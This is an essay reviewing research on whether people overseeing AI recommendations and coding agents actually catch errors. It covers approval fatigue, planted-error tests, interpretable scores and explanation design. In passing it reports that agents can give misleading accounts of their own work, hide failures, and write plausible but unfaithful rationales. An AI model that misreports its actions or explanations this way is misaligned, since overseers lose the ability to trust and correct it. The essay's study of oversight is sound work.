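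The preparation also has to happen. Schraagen points out that military targeting may involve hundreds of people working for months, so the person who gives final approval doesn't have to work everything out alone. That person can reasonably rely on their analysis if they did it. If the officers' account of Lavender is right, the army had dropped much of that earlier work, and 20 seconds at final approval could not replace it.

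Rehearsal may teach the wrong habits if it is always hurried. Swaroop and colleagues found that people kept working fast after the time limits were removed. They attribute this to the earlier time pressure, though practice with the puzzles could explain some of it. If they are right, doctors trained only against the clock might skip checks on quiet days too. Slow rehearsals, in which doctors predict the system's output and explain what would change it, would let them learn the interactions between factors before they have to recognise one in thirty seconds.

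## Do people notice when the recommendation they approve is wrong?

A doctor who has learned how the system works should be able to refuse wrong recommendations more often than correct ones. A hospital can check whether she does this without asking her anything, as long as it later finds out which recommendations were wrong.

Suppose four doctors each receive 400 recommendations, of which 380 are correct and 20 are wrong. These numbers are only an illustration.

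| Doctor | Correct, accepted | Correct, refused | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks carefully | 376 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 95% |
| Refuses one in 20 at random | 361 | 19 | 19 | 1 | 95% |
| Accepts everything | 380 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Refuses half at random | 190 | 190 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

The careful doctor refuses 80 per cent of the wrong recommendations and about 1 per cent of the correct ones, a difference of about 79 percentage points. The doctor who refuses one in 20 at random refuses 5 per cent of each, so the difference is zero. Both doctors approve 95 per cent of recommendations, so a hospital that recorded only approval rates could not tell them apart.

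Counting the mistakes a doctor catches isn't enough either. The doctor who rejects half of all recommendations catches 10 of the 20 wrong ones, but also rejects 190 correct ones.

The difference between the two refusal rates is still an imperfect measure of understanding, because a good diagnostician might refuse the wrong recommendations without knowing anything about how the system works, and a doctor who understands the system perfectly can still miss a false lactate reading. But if the difference is close to zero when the doctor had evidence of the mistakes in front of her, any understanding she has of the system is not helping her oversee it.

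Whether people notice wrong recommendations is hard to measure when the system rarely makes them. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, a doctor who sees 400 will probably have no mistakes to catch. Researchers can instead plant known errors in the system's output and count how many the reviewers find, a method Mitchell and colleagues call using canaries. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes the same test for any executive who claims that human oversight makes an AI system safe.

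### Automation bias and the opposite mistake

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily, causes the mistakes in the "wrong, accepted" column. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* cites early flight simulations in which faulty advice led experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions.

Doctors also accept wrong recommendations. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites research in which experienced physicians examining mammograms failed to overrule wrong advice in 33 to 48 per cent of cases. In another study it cites, physicians read electrocardiograms more accurately when the system's advice was correct. When the advice was occasionally wrong, they did much worse than they had without help, so some must have abandoned readings they would otherwise have got right.

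People also refuse advice they should accept. According to In-Mind, when an AI is more accurate than a person, the two together often do worse than the AI alone. In one study of lung scans, experienced radiologists were right about 60 per cent of the time and the AI about 80 per cent. The article suggests that people responsible for a decision feel they ought to contribute to it, and that they underestimate an AI's accuracy even after seeing the statistics.

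People trust machines both too much and too little. A doctor who accepts some recommendations and refuses others, but can't tell which are wrong, will accept some wrong ones and refuse some correct ones. Telling her to be more sceptical would lead her to accept fewer wrong recommendations but also to refuse more correct ones.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

A trial published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026 tested whether doctors notice when an AI stops working. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent to about 58. These figures come from Neely's summary of the trial.

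Only six of the 48 physicians (12.5 per cent) said without prompting that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 18 (37.5 per cent) said so. In the last block, the group that had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer scored 52 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the group that saw the answer first.

The physicians did not reliably override the AI, as Neely concludes, but they overrode it more often than one might expect. In the last block, every answer from the AI was wrong, so a physician could be right only by disagreeing with it. Their accuracy of 58 per cent therefore means they rejected at least 58 per cent of its answers.

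We can estimate that participants rejected between 10 and 21 per cent of the AI's correct answers in the first block. Copying the AI every time would have scored 90 per cent, but they scored 81 per cent, so they must have rejected at least nine of the 90 correct answers in every 100 cases. If they also caught all ten of the AI's mistakes, they must have rejected 19.

The physicians seem to have rejected the AI's wrong answers much more often than its correct ones. The comparison is rough because the last block also had deliberately mismatched audio and visual cues, which could have made the physicians disagree with the AI more often whatever it recommended.

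Most of the physicians didn't notice that the whole system had failed. A physician can disagree with an AI about one patient after another and treat each case as an ordinary mistake. If they had realised that it was now always wrong, they could at least have ruled out whatever it recommended. They failed to understand when the system was reliable, which is a different problem from not understanding why it gave a particular answer.

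The four-factor limit does not explain that failure well. The physicians were judging one kind of evidence, heart sounds, with visual cues to help. A heart sound has many features, such as pitch, loudness and timing, but a trained physician usually hears them as one pattern. The physicians also did not have to relate a list of separate readings to notice that the AI kept getting cases wrong.

Neely acknowledges other limits of the trial. It tested a single skill in a laboratory, 38 per cent of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice. The researchers call their results initial evidence. Physicians who found heart sounds difficult may also have had good reason to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

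### Written reasons and agreement

An operator might catch more mistakes if the system gave its reasons. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Narrative AI Advantage*. They had 72 experts and 156 community screeners assess 48 proposals for improving access to health care, all entries to a competition run by MIT Solve.

Some screeners worked alone. Others saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4 to pass or fail the proposal, with or without a rationale. The rationale was not a record of how the model reached its recommendation. Lane and colleagues stress that the model produces the recommendation and the rationale in the same way, by generating likely text, so a rationale can be plausible without being accurate.

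Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those without it. When the AI's recommendation came with a rationale, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria, but the rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria, which they could check against facts. Experts and non-experts behaved alike.

This suggests that written reasons have the most influence when the reader has little to check them against. The researchers also tracked mouse clicks. Screeners who engaged more with a recommendation to fail a proposal on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a rationale to read. Checking the reasons may have exposed mistakes, or people who already disagreed may have clicked around for support.

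Agreeing with the AI more often improves decisions only if its advice is right. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,002 decisions from the experiment. Screeners with AI help made better decisions than those without it, but adding a rationale increased agreement with the AI without improving decision quality. The additional agreement must therefore have included enough bad advice to cancel out any benefit from the good.

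*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on a newer version of the research, in which recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. Screeners who were given reasons were more likely to reject proposals that an independent expert panel thought should go forward. The researchers describe this as a loss of "productive overrides", cases where a person correctly refuses bad advice. The panel's opinion is a reasonable standard, but it isn't a fact like a patient's diagnosis, so some of these "mistakes" may be matters of taste.

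*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment that varied how persuasive a language model's explanations were. People were about as accurate with an explanation as with the prediction alone, regardless of how persuasive the explanation was. Exploratory analyses suggested that more persuasive explanations may have slowed people down and made them worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones, which an overseer needs to be able to do.

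Asking the AI follow-up questions may not help either, because its replies are not an independent check on its recommendation. MIT Sloan describes a study of 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG who used GPT-4 to recommend one of a fictitious company's clothing brands for investment. Many asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its suggestions, and the researchers catalogued the persuasive tactics in its replies.

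### Staff who overruled the model they could follow

People who understand a model's calculation can also use that knowledge to refuse good advice. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of employees at a fashion company who decided how many products to send to each store. They had recommendations from a model they could interpret for half of the decisions, and from one they could not interpret for the other half.

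Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. The interpretable model was a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. The other model used machine learning on 16 weeks of data and accounted for promotions and holidays.

When employees felt very uncertain about what would sell, they accepted more recommendations from the model they couldn't interpret than from the simple one, and they performed better with it. The two models performed about equally well, so the difference in results came largely from how employees used the advice. When employees overruled the simple model, stores ran out of stock more often and sold less.

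DeStefano and colleagues then interviewed 14 people at the company, ten of whom made these decisions. When the simple model recommended something surprising, employees invented stories about how its inputs had led to that output and used them to justify overruling it. The researchers call this overconfident troubleshooting, and it resembles the illusion of explanatory depth.

This is a problem for the four-factor claim, because a weighted average of three weeks' sales has about three inputs and no interactions, which is well within any proposed limit. Employees could follow the sum and still not know when to trust the result, perhaps because predicting fashion was harder than understanding the model.

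But the study doesn't show that people should prefer models they can't interpret. Employees knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model, which gave them another reason to accept it. The researchers attribute the higher acceptance to the combination of their colleagues' involvement and employees' inability to interrogate the model.

Other studies have instead found that interpretable models can lead people to rely on them too much. *On Interpretability and Overreliance* compared decisions made with a black-box model and with an interpretable one, controlling for participants' prior beliefs, and found that the amount of overreliance varied from model to model. In the apartment experiments, people who saw a model's workings also stayed closer to its price when that price was absurd. Seeing a model's workings evidently changes how much people rely on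 it, but does not consistently help them rely on it at the right times.

### Approving what an AI agent does

The doctor receives one recommendation about one patient, while someone supervising an AI agent may be asked every few minutes for permission to run a command, change a file or send data somewhere. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97 per cent of these requests.

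That figure can't show whether users are paying attention. Most commands are probably safe, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them, just as the careful doctor accepted 95 per cent of her recommendations.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to use the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. They refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time.

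Ordinary users refuse 3 per cent of requests, so the testers may have been slightly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a normal one. The comparison is rough because it involves two different groups of people, but the difference is far smaller than the careful doctor's 79 points.

About 17 per cent of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who saw it after 50 or more earlier requests. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late results come from different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been quick to approve things from the start.

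These results also call for caution because Anthropic published them in support of a product that reduces the number of permission requests, and the testers were not risking their own code. A programmer working on her company's live database might read the requests more carefully. But Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

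Users reject 39 per cent of the plans an agent presents, 13 times the rate for single commands. A plan normally contains more to consider than a single command, which suggests that the amount of information is not the main problem. Users may reject plans because they want something done differently, not because they have found a mistake, but they are at least reading them.

However, an agent can present a good plan and still act badly. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They add that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, such as reports that conceal failures. A developer who approves a plan without checking what the agent then does relies on the agent to have described its intentions accurately.

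Careless approval may also affect later systems. If developers train an agent by treating approvals as evidence of good work, they may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk but report no experiment that demonstrates it.

### Why people approve without checking

Uncritical approval is not, by itself, evidence that a recommendation had too many factors. Operators may give up when they cannot relate all the factors, as the four-factor argument suggests, but people in these studies approved bad advice about single commands and refused good advice from a model with three inputs. In the apartment experiments, which varied the number of factors, that number had no strong effect on whether people corrected the model's mistakes.

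Habit explains the programming results better. The dangerous commands were obvious enough that people should have noticed them just by reading, and those who had already answered many requests refused least often. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that users will adapt to AI agents as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference may make adaptation harder, but it doesn't rule it out.

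Incentives also matter, because checking takes effort and usually finds nothing. If the doctor takes a minute to check each recommendation, she spends 20 minutes for each mistake she could find when the system is wrong once in 20 cases, and nearly 17 hours when it is wrong once in 1,000. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research finding that the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as an AI becomes more reliable. An organisation might then rationally accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps its staff alert.

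Some people have a financial reason to avoid an AI's explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and used an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised borrowers who were women or not white, participants were more likely to overrule its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided purely financial explanations less, so a dislike of extra reading doesn't fully explain their behaviour.

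In another experiment, Chan found that participants undervalued explanations even when combining them with their own information would have made their decisions more accurate. So people may miss useful explanations even when they have no motive to avoid them.

Operators may also lack independent information, such as a second lactate test. Lane's results fit this explanation, since rationales had more influence on judgements that screeners could not check. The explanation fits the heart-sound trial less well, because the physicians could hear the heart themselves.

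The remaining explanation is lost skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": as a machine takes over more of a job, its operators get less practice, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this already applies to AI agents, and that overseeing them erodes the skills needed to do it. Their paper reviews existing research and reports no new experiment. The single-session studies of 1,053 testers and 48 physicians can show how poorly people oversee a system before any loss of skill, but not whether skills decline over years.

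A hospital could test these explanations by planting mistakes in practice sessions that use past patients' records. A doctor can spot some mistakes from a single reading, such as points added for low blood pressure when the value is 110. To spot others, she would have to relate four or five readings to one another. If rested doctors with enough time caught the simple mistakes but missed the complicated ones, that would support the explanation that people can relate only a limited number of factors. If doctors missed both kinds and did worse late in a shift, habit or fatigue would be a more likely explanation.

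The hospital could also offer some doctors a reward for each mistake they catch, let others request a repeat test, and compare doctors who have used the system for years with new colleagues. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may turn the results into a performance target. Doctors might then learn to spot planted mistakes without getting better at spotting real ones.

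## Can a many-factor recommendation be presented so that it is understood in time?

A hospital may be unable to give a doctor more than thirty seconds to read a recommendation, but it can choose what she reads in that time. Designers can base the recommendation on fewer factors, show only the most important ones, group them, teach operators beforehand how the model works, or tell them what would change its output. Any of these can make a screen easier to read, but an operator who understands the screen may still not understand the recommendation.

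### Using fewer factors

The most direct solution is to use a system that needs fewer factors. Many such systems are point scores, which add small whole numbers for a few facts about a case, like the hospital's invented system. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) builds on SLIM, a method by Ustun and Rudin that searches for the best combination of small whole-number weights.

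*Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017) describes a quicker method. Software selects a few useful factors, fits a weight to each, then rescales the weights and rounds them to whole numbers. The researchers first built such a score, using two factors they chose themselves, for US judges deciding whether a defendant can go home before trial or must post bail.

| Age | Points | Court dates missed before | Points |
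|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

A judge who released everyone with fewer than 10.5 points would release a 35-year-old who had missed one court date (8 points) but set bail for a 24-year-old with the same record (12 points). Jung and colleagues estimated from 165,000 cases of nonviolent offences that this rule would release 84 per cent of defendants instead of 69 per cent. The share who failed to appear in court would rise only from 13.3 to 13.6 per cent. A random forest with 64 factors did almost no better.

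These are estimates because nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have come to court. The researchers therefore checked how much the estimates would change if judges had acted on a relevant fact missing from the records. The change was typically half a percentage point, or about one point under more extreme assumptions.

Bail may be an unusually easy case because two factors contain most of the useful information. The researchers also tested their method on 22 public data sets. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 50 per cent for guessing. Simple scores with at most five factors averaged 87 per cent, and random forests with an average of 38 factors reached 92 per cent.

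To explain why the loss is so small, Jung and colleagues treat a simple score as an accurate score plus random noise. Let γ be the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the accurate score among cases with the same outcome. Then:

AUC of simple score = Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(AUC of accurate score) / √(1 + γ))

Here Φ converts a distance from the average, in standard deviations, into the share of a normal distribution that lies below it. If the accurate score has an AUC of 92 per cent, adding noise with half the score's variance (γ = 0.5) lowers the AUC to about 87 per cent, and adding noise with the same variance (γ = 1) lowers it to about 84 per cent. Even a quite rough score can therefore put most cases in the right order.

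But dropping a factor can add systematic error rather than random noise. If the hospital removed beta blockers from its system, every patient who takes them and has a pulse between 81 and 100 would lose two points, and the system would no longer recommend intensive care for the feverish man. If few patients take the drug, the hospital would hardly notice the drop in the system's average accuracy.

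Newer scores show a similar trade-off. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) compares point scores with XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. On four yes-or-no prediction tasks, the scores' AUC was 0.3 to 2.5 percentage points lower than XGBoost's. For predicting quantities, their errors were 8 to 31 per cent larger. The scores leave out interactions by design, so they could not include the hospital's rule about pulse and beta blockers.

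These scores are simple enough to work out by hand, but not necessarily in thirty seconds. The yes-or-no scores needed 17 rules on average, each a single threshold such as being over 60. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) points out that adding up unequal points can also be more demanding than using a short checklist in which every item counts the same. A hospital could make its score easier by recommending intensive care for any patient with, say, five of seven warning signs, but the score would then treat a high lactate and an age over 70 as equally important.

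Some evidence suggests that people can use simple rules well. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which military officers trained on simple rules made decisions as accurately as officers trained on more complex methods. According to the paper, however, some highly relevant information may not be available to an algorithm, and in that case we would want judges to look at the individual.

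Showing fewer factors in an explanation may help less than expected when the model still uses all of them. In *Rules or Weights?*, 340 people tried to predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six attributes. Some saw explanations that gave weights for three attributes, and others saw weights for all six. A separate group saw decision trees that were two or three questions deep. The smaller explanations made no significant difference to how well people predicted the network's output or found a change that would reverse it. Three and six lie on either side of the supposed limit of four, so this result counts against a sharp break there. But some versions of the experiment may have had only about 20 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect.

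### Showing only the main reasons

A hospital that needs all eight factors in its model can still leave some of them off the screen. Similarly, US credit law, under Regulation B, requires a lender that refuses an application to disclose its principal reasons. In its official commentary, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advises that more than four reasons are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant", though it sets no fixed number.

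This is weak support for the four-factor claim because the paragraph gives no evidence for the number and does not mention memory. The rule is also meant for an applicant who can read a letter at leisure and has no decision to approve. It shows that regulators thought a short list more useful than a long one, which few people dispute.

In its commentary, the CFPB is stricter about the accuracy of a lender's reasons than about their length. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, so a lender can't replace a complicated reason with a simpler one that the applicant would find easier to accept.

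A short list of reasons can be accurate and still not justify a recommendation. If the screen showed the doctor only the four largest contributions to the man's score, they would add up to 7 points, one short of the threshold for the recommendation.

Four factors would be enough for some patients but not others, so the hospital would do better to list as many as it takes to reach the threshold, or to state how many points come from the factors it leaves out.

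### Grouping the factors

Instead of leaving factors out, a designer can put related ones under the same heading. The doctor's screen might look like this:

| Heading | Readings | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Circulation | Pulse, beta blockers, blood pressure, lactate | 4 |
| Breathing | Breathing rate | 2 |
| Infection | Temperature, white-cell count | 2 |
| Age | Age | 1 |

She now has four subtotals to compare instead of eight readings. This is a form of conceptual chunking, Halford's term for merging several variables into one. It works here partly because pulse and beta blockers, the only pair that interacts, are under the same heading. The subtotals add up, so she can compare them without thinking about the interaction.

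If the designer put beta blockers under "medicines" instead, that heading would have no points and the operator might ignore it. Grouping factors by medical meaning can therefore produce a different screen from grouping them by how the model works, and only the second spares the operator from working out the interactions.

Subtotals are less helpful when she doubts a reading. If she suspects that the lactate is wrong, she can't tell from the circulation subtotal of 4 how many points to take away, so she has to open the heading and deal with the separate readings again.

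There is little evidence that grouping helps operators. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) grouped related features on a display about house prices but did not compare it with an ungrouped version, so their results can't show the effect of the grouping.

### Learning the model before the decision

An operator needs less information on the screen if she already knows how the model usually works. Bo and colleagues tried to make a house-price model easier to learn by separating its usual behaviour from its exceptions. People learned one set of weights for ordinary houses and a list of changes for houses of 2,500 square feet or more. Each additional thousand square feet added $95,000 to the price of an ordinary house, and the change for larger houses raised that amount by $120,000. The software kept as many changes as possible at zero so that people had fewer numbers to remember.

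The researchers compared this with three alternatives. The table shows the average difference between each explanation's estimate and the output of the AI, a random forest.

| Explanation | Average difference from the AI |
|---|---|
| One set of weights for all houses | $68,400 |
| Basic weights plus changes for large houses | $53,800 |
| Two separate sets of weights | $48,500 |
| New weights for every house | $32,400 |

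The 160 participants each received one kind of explanation. For each of 30 houses, they estimated the AI's price without seeing the explanation, then estimated it again with the explanation in view. On the first attempt, people who had learned a single set of weights were wrong by an average of $270,100, and the others by $172,600. People with a single set and people with basic weights plus changes took about 47 seconds, while the other two groups took about 56 seconds.

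Showing people basic weights plus changes therefore made them about as accurate as the more detailed explanations did, and as quick as the simplest one did. New weights for every house matched the AI's behavior most closely, but when working from memory, people who had seen them did worse on large houses than people who had learned about large houses as a group.

Bo and colleagues used only four factors, to limit the load on participants, so the experiment can't show that this method lets people deal with more. The results were also far from good enough for a hospital, since an error of $172,600 is about 29 per cent of the average price and 47 seconds is longer than the doctor has. Another 336 people failed the screening questions, so the participants were probably better than average at this kind of task.

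The hospital's system would suit this method better because it has one exception. A trainer could teach doctors the ordinary points first and then the lower pulse limit for patients on beta blockers. On the ward, the screen would only have to flag the exception when it applied.

Abdul and colleagues tried to measure how much effort an explanation takes to read. Their displays showed how each factor affects house prices, using a line graph for some factors and a bar for others. They counted the sections of each curved line between its turning points, on the theory that people take in one section at a time. They then timed 305 people as they studied displays of 4, 8 or 12 factors, and fitted this equation:

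log(reading time) = 0.039 × curved sections + 0.071 × straight-line graphs + 0.048 × bars + other terms

If these are natural logarithms, each additional bar increases reading time by about 5 per cent, so eight bars take about 21 per cent longer to read than four. The equation describes a gradual increase, but it could not have shown a jump at five factors. It explained only about a third of the variation in log reading time, so designers can use it as a rough guide but not to predict how long an individual doctor will take.

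In their main experiment, Abdul and colleagues compared three displays of a house-price model. One used only bars, one used a curved line for each factor, and their own design, COGAM, used curves only where they added the most accuracy. About 130 people saw the bars, about 130 saw COGAM, and 120 saw the full set of curves. COGAM and the bars were equally quick to read and equally easy to remember, and both were quicker to read and easier to remember than the full set of curves.

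The order reversed when people had to say how much a price would change if one factor changed. They did best with the full curves, then COGAM, then the bars, even though they could see the display again while they answered. One participant complained of having to do too much of the arithmetic with the bars. So the displays that were easiest to read and remember were not the best for answering what-if questions, which are much closer to what an operator needs to know.

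### Telling the operator what would change

If people struggle to work out what would change a recommendation, the system can show them. In *Rules or Weights?*, participants also had to change one attribute of a wine or mushroom so that the neural network would classify it differently. For wine, people who had learned weights succeeded 43.6 per cent of the time, compared with 26.8 per cent for people who had learned rules. Some attempts failed because the network's classification changed at different values from those implied by the simplified weights and rules. This is another reason to give the task to software instead of the operator, since software can rerun the model with a changed input and report the true result.

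Software could easily give the doctor this kind of answer. The man's score is one point above the threshold, so the recommendation would change if he lost the two points for any one of pulse, breathing rate or lactate. It would also change if he lost the points for any two of age, temperature and white-cell count. These two sentences cover every way lost points could reverse the recommendation, and neither requires her to add anything up.

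Such an explanation is contrastive, meaning it explains why the system recommended one thing instead of another. The doctor mainly wants to know why the man should go to intensive care instead of staying on a ward, which is a narrower question than why he scored 9. His temperature helps explain the 9, but on its own it doesn't change where he should go.

Counterfactual explanations have drawbacks too. A model with dozens of factors can have thousands of combinations of changes that would reverse its output, and showing only one may suggest that nothing else matters. People in an earlier study also reported that counterfactual explanations were harder to understand than a list of contributions. And an operator could mistake a fact about the model for a fact about the patient. If doctors gave the man fluids and his lactate fell below 2, the system would stop recommending intensive care, but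 he would still have the infection.

### Asking the operator to judge

The methods so far make the system's recommendation easier to understand, which could also make it easier to accept without thinking. A designer can instead show the evidence on both sides. The doctor might see high lactate and fast breathing as reasons for the move, and normal blood pressure and the other patient's need for the bed as reasons against it. This would at least remind her that refusing is a serious option. But if the system selects the evidence for both lists, a factor missing from its data, such as a recent seizure, will appear in neither.

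In another design, she gives her own judgement before she sees the recommendation. The evidence is mixed. Judging first made hurried people less likely to follow poor advice in Swaroop's second experiment, but physicians in the heart-sound trial who judged first did worse once the AI had failed completely. Judging first also takes time. Hurried people in Swaroop's first experiment spent about 17 seconds more per alien. A doctor with thirty seconds could perhaps answer one short question first, such as whether the man looks ill enough for intensive care.

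The system could also give recommendations only when the operator needs them. In an experiment by Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess, described in a Stanford article that Forbes India carried in February 2026, people made 25 simulated hiring decisions. They decided more accurately with an algorithm that gave recommendations only when they were likely to be uncertain or wrong than with one that simply made predictions or with no algorithm.

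Fewer recommendations would leave more time for each one and might reduce approval fatigue. But the hospital would have to know which patients its doctors tend to misjudge, and doctors might start to take the lack of a recommendation as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### When an easy explanation is untrue

Suppose an AI writes this explanation for the doctor: "He has a fever, he is confused and his lactate is high, which together suggest sepsis." She could read it in a few seconds and would probably agree with it, but it describes why a doctor might recommend intensive care, not why the system did. The man's confusion is not one of the system's eight factors, and the explanation omits the beta blockers, without which the system would not have recommended the move.

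Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller (2022), in *Mediators*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince the reader, from faithful ones, which truthfully reflect what happened inside the model. They warn that explanations in ordinary language tend to be more plausible than other kinds but can cause unwarranted trust, because developers usually train the models that write them to imitate reasons people found acceptable.

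Their paper gives the example of software that decides whether a film review is positive. The software classifies the phrase "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" as positive. A natural explanation would be that unpredictable comedies are funny. But another method of analysis finds that replacing "best" with "finest" flips the answer to negative, which nobody who read the natural explanation would expect.

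Feldhus and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that models which write free-form reasons could not produce faithful explanations, and a 2020 suggestion that fully faithful explanations may be impossible. Language models have improved greatly since then, but better-written explanations aren't necessarily more faithful. Lane and colleagues (2025) and Mitchell and colleagues (2026) give similar warnings about newer systems. A more fluent model could even make the problem worse, because its false explanations would be harder to recognise.

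A developer can test a stated reason by changing it and running the model again. If the AI names high lactate as the deciding factor, a normal lactate should change the recommendation. The test can mislead when several readings contribute to a recommendation but no single change would reverse it, as with a patient who has 11 points in the hospital's system. The developer then has to change several readings at once. The hospital's system has only a few hundred combinations of readings that differ in points, so software can check them all, but a model with 60 factors has far too many to check.

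Feldhus and colleagues propose to avoid overloading people by giving them one short explanation at a time and letting them ask for more. A person could ask what would happen without a certain word, or what would change the prediction. Several methods of analysing the model would produce the answers, and a separate program would put them into ordinary language. This makes the answers easier to check than if the model wrote a defence of its own output. The doctor would probably have time for one question, so the first explanation has to contain whatever she is most likely to need.

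### The recommendation rewritten

An honest short explanation therefore has to do more than list a few reasons. It should name the factors that decide the case, mention what it leaves out, point out any interaction that matters and warn the reader if the decision margin is thin. For the man with a fever, the screen could read:

> The recommendation is to treat for sepsis and move the patient to intensive care, using the last free bed. It is a close call, with 9 points where 8 are needed. It would reverse if any one of these lost its points: lactate 3.1 (limit 2), breathing rate 26 (limit 22), or pulse 85 (limit 80 on beta blockers, otherwise 100). It would also reverse if any two of these did: age 72, temperature 39.1, and white cells 14. Blood pressure, at 110, adds no points. The score does not consider that a recent seizure can raise lactate and breathing rate.

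The message includes all eight factors, but the doctor doesn't have to relate them all to one another. The software has already done the addition, and the only interaction she needs to understand is between the pulse and the beta blockers. At 200 words a minute, she could read the message in about 23 seconds. That leaves very little time to think, and text full of numbers may take longer to read. A doctor who had practised with this layout could look at the second and third lines first and read the rest only if something seemed wrong.

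Someone who has read the message should know what she is approving, including that the other patient will not get the bed. She should also pass most counterfactual tests. If the man tells her that he stopped taking beta blockers a month ago, she can work out that the limit for his pulse is really 100, so 85 should earn no points and the recommendation would reverse. The message doesn't state this outright, so a correct answer would be evidence that she understood the message and wasn't just repeating it. She should pass a verification test as well, because she could reject "low blood pressure" as a reason.

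She would fail some other tests. Suppose an examiner asked what would happen if the man's lactate were normal but his blood pressure were 95. The score would still be 9, but she couldn't work that out because the message doesn't show how many points low blood pressure adds. For the same reason, she couldn't predict the system's output for the 45-year-old woman in the simulation test. To pass these tests, she would have to learn the point system in training.

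The last line of the message helps her judge whether the system is reliable for this patient, but it covers only a weakness the hospital already knows about. If the hospital added a line for every known weakness, she couldn't read the message in time.

This message is possible because the hospital's system is nearly additive and has few factors. The spam filter that Fernandes and Rocha studied needed an average of 28 factors to settle a case, and no layout would let a person check 28 readings in thirty seconds. An AI that can't give a short, true explanation should report that, so the hospital can send the case to someone with more time. If it produces a tidy summary instead, the doctor can't tell this recommendation from the ones she can understand.
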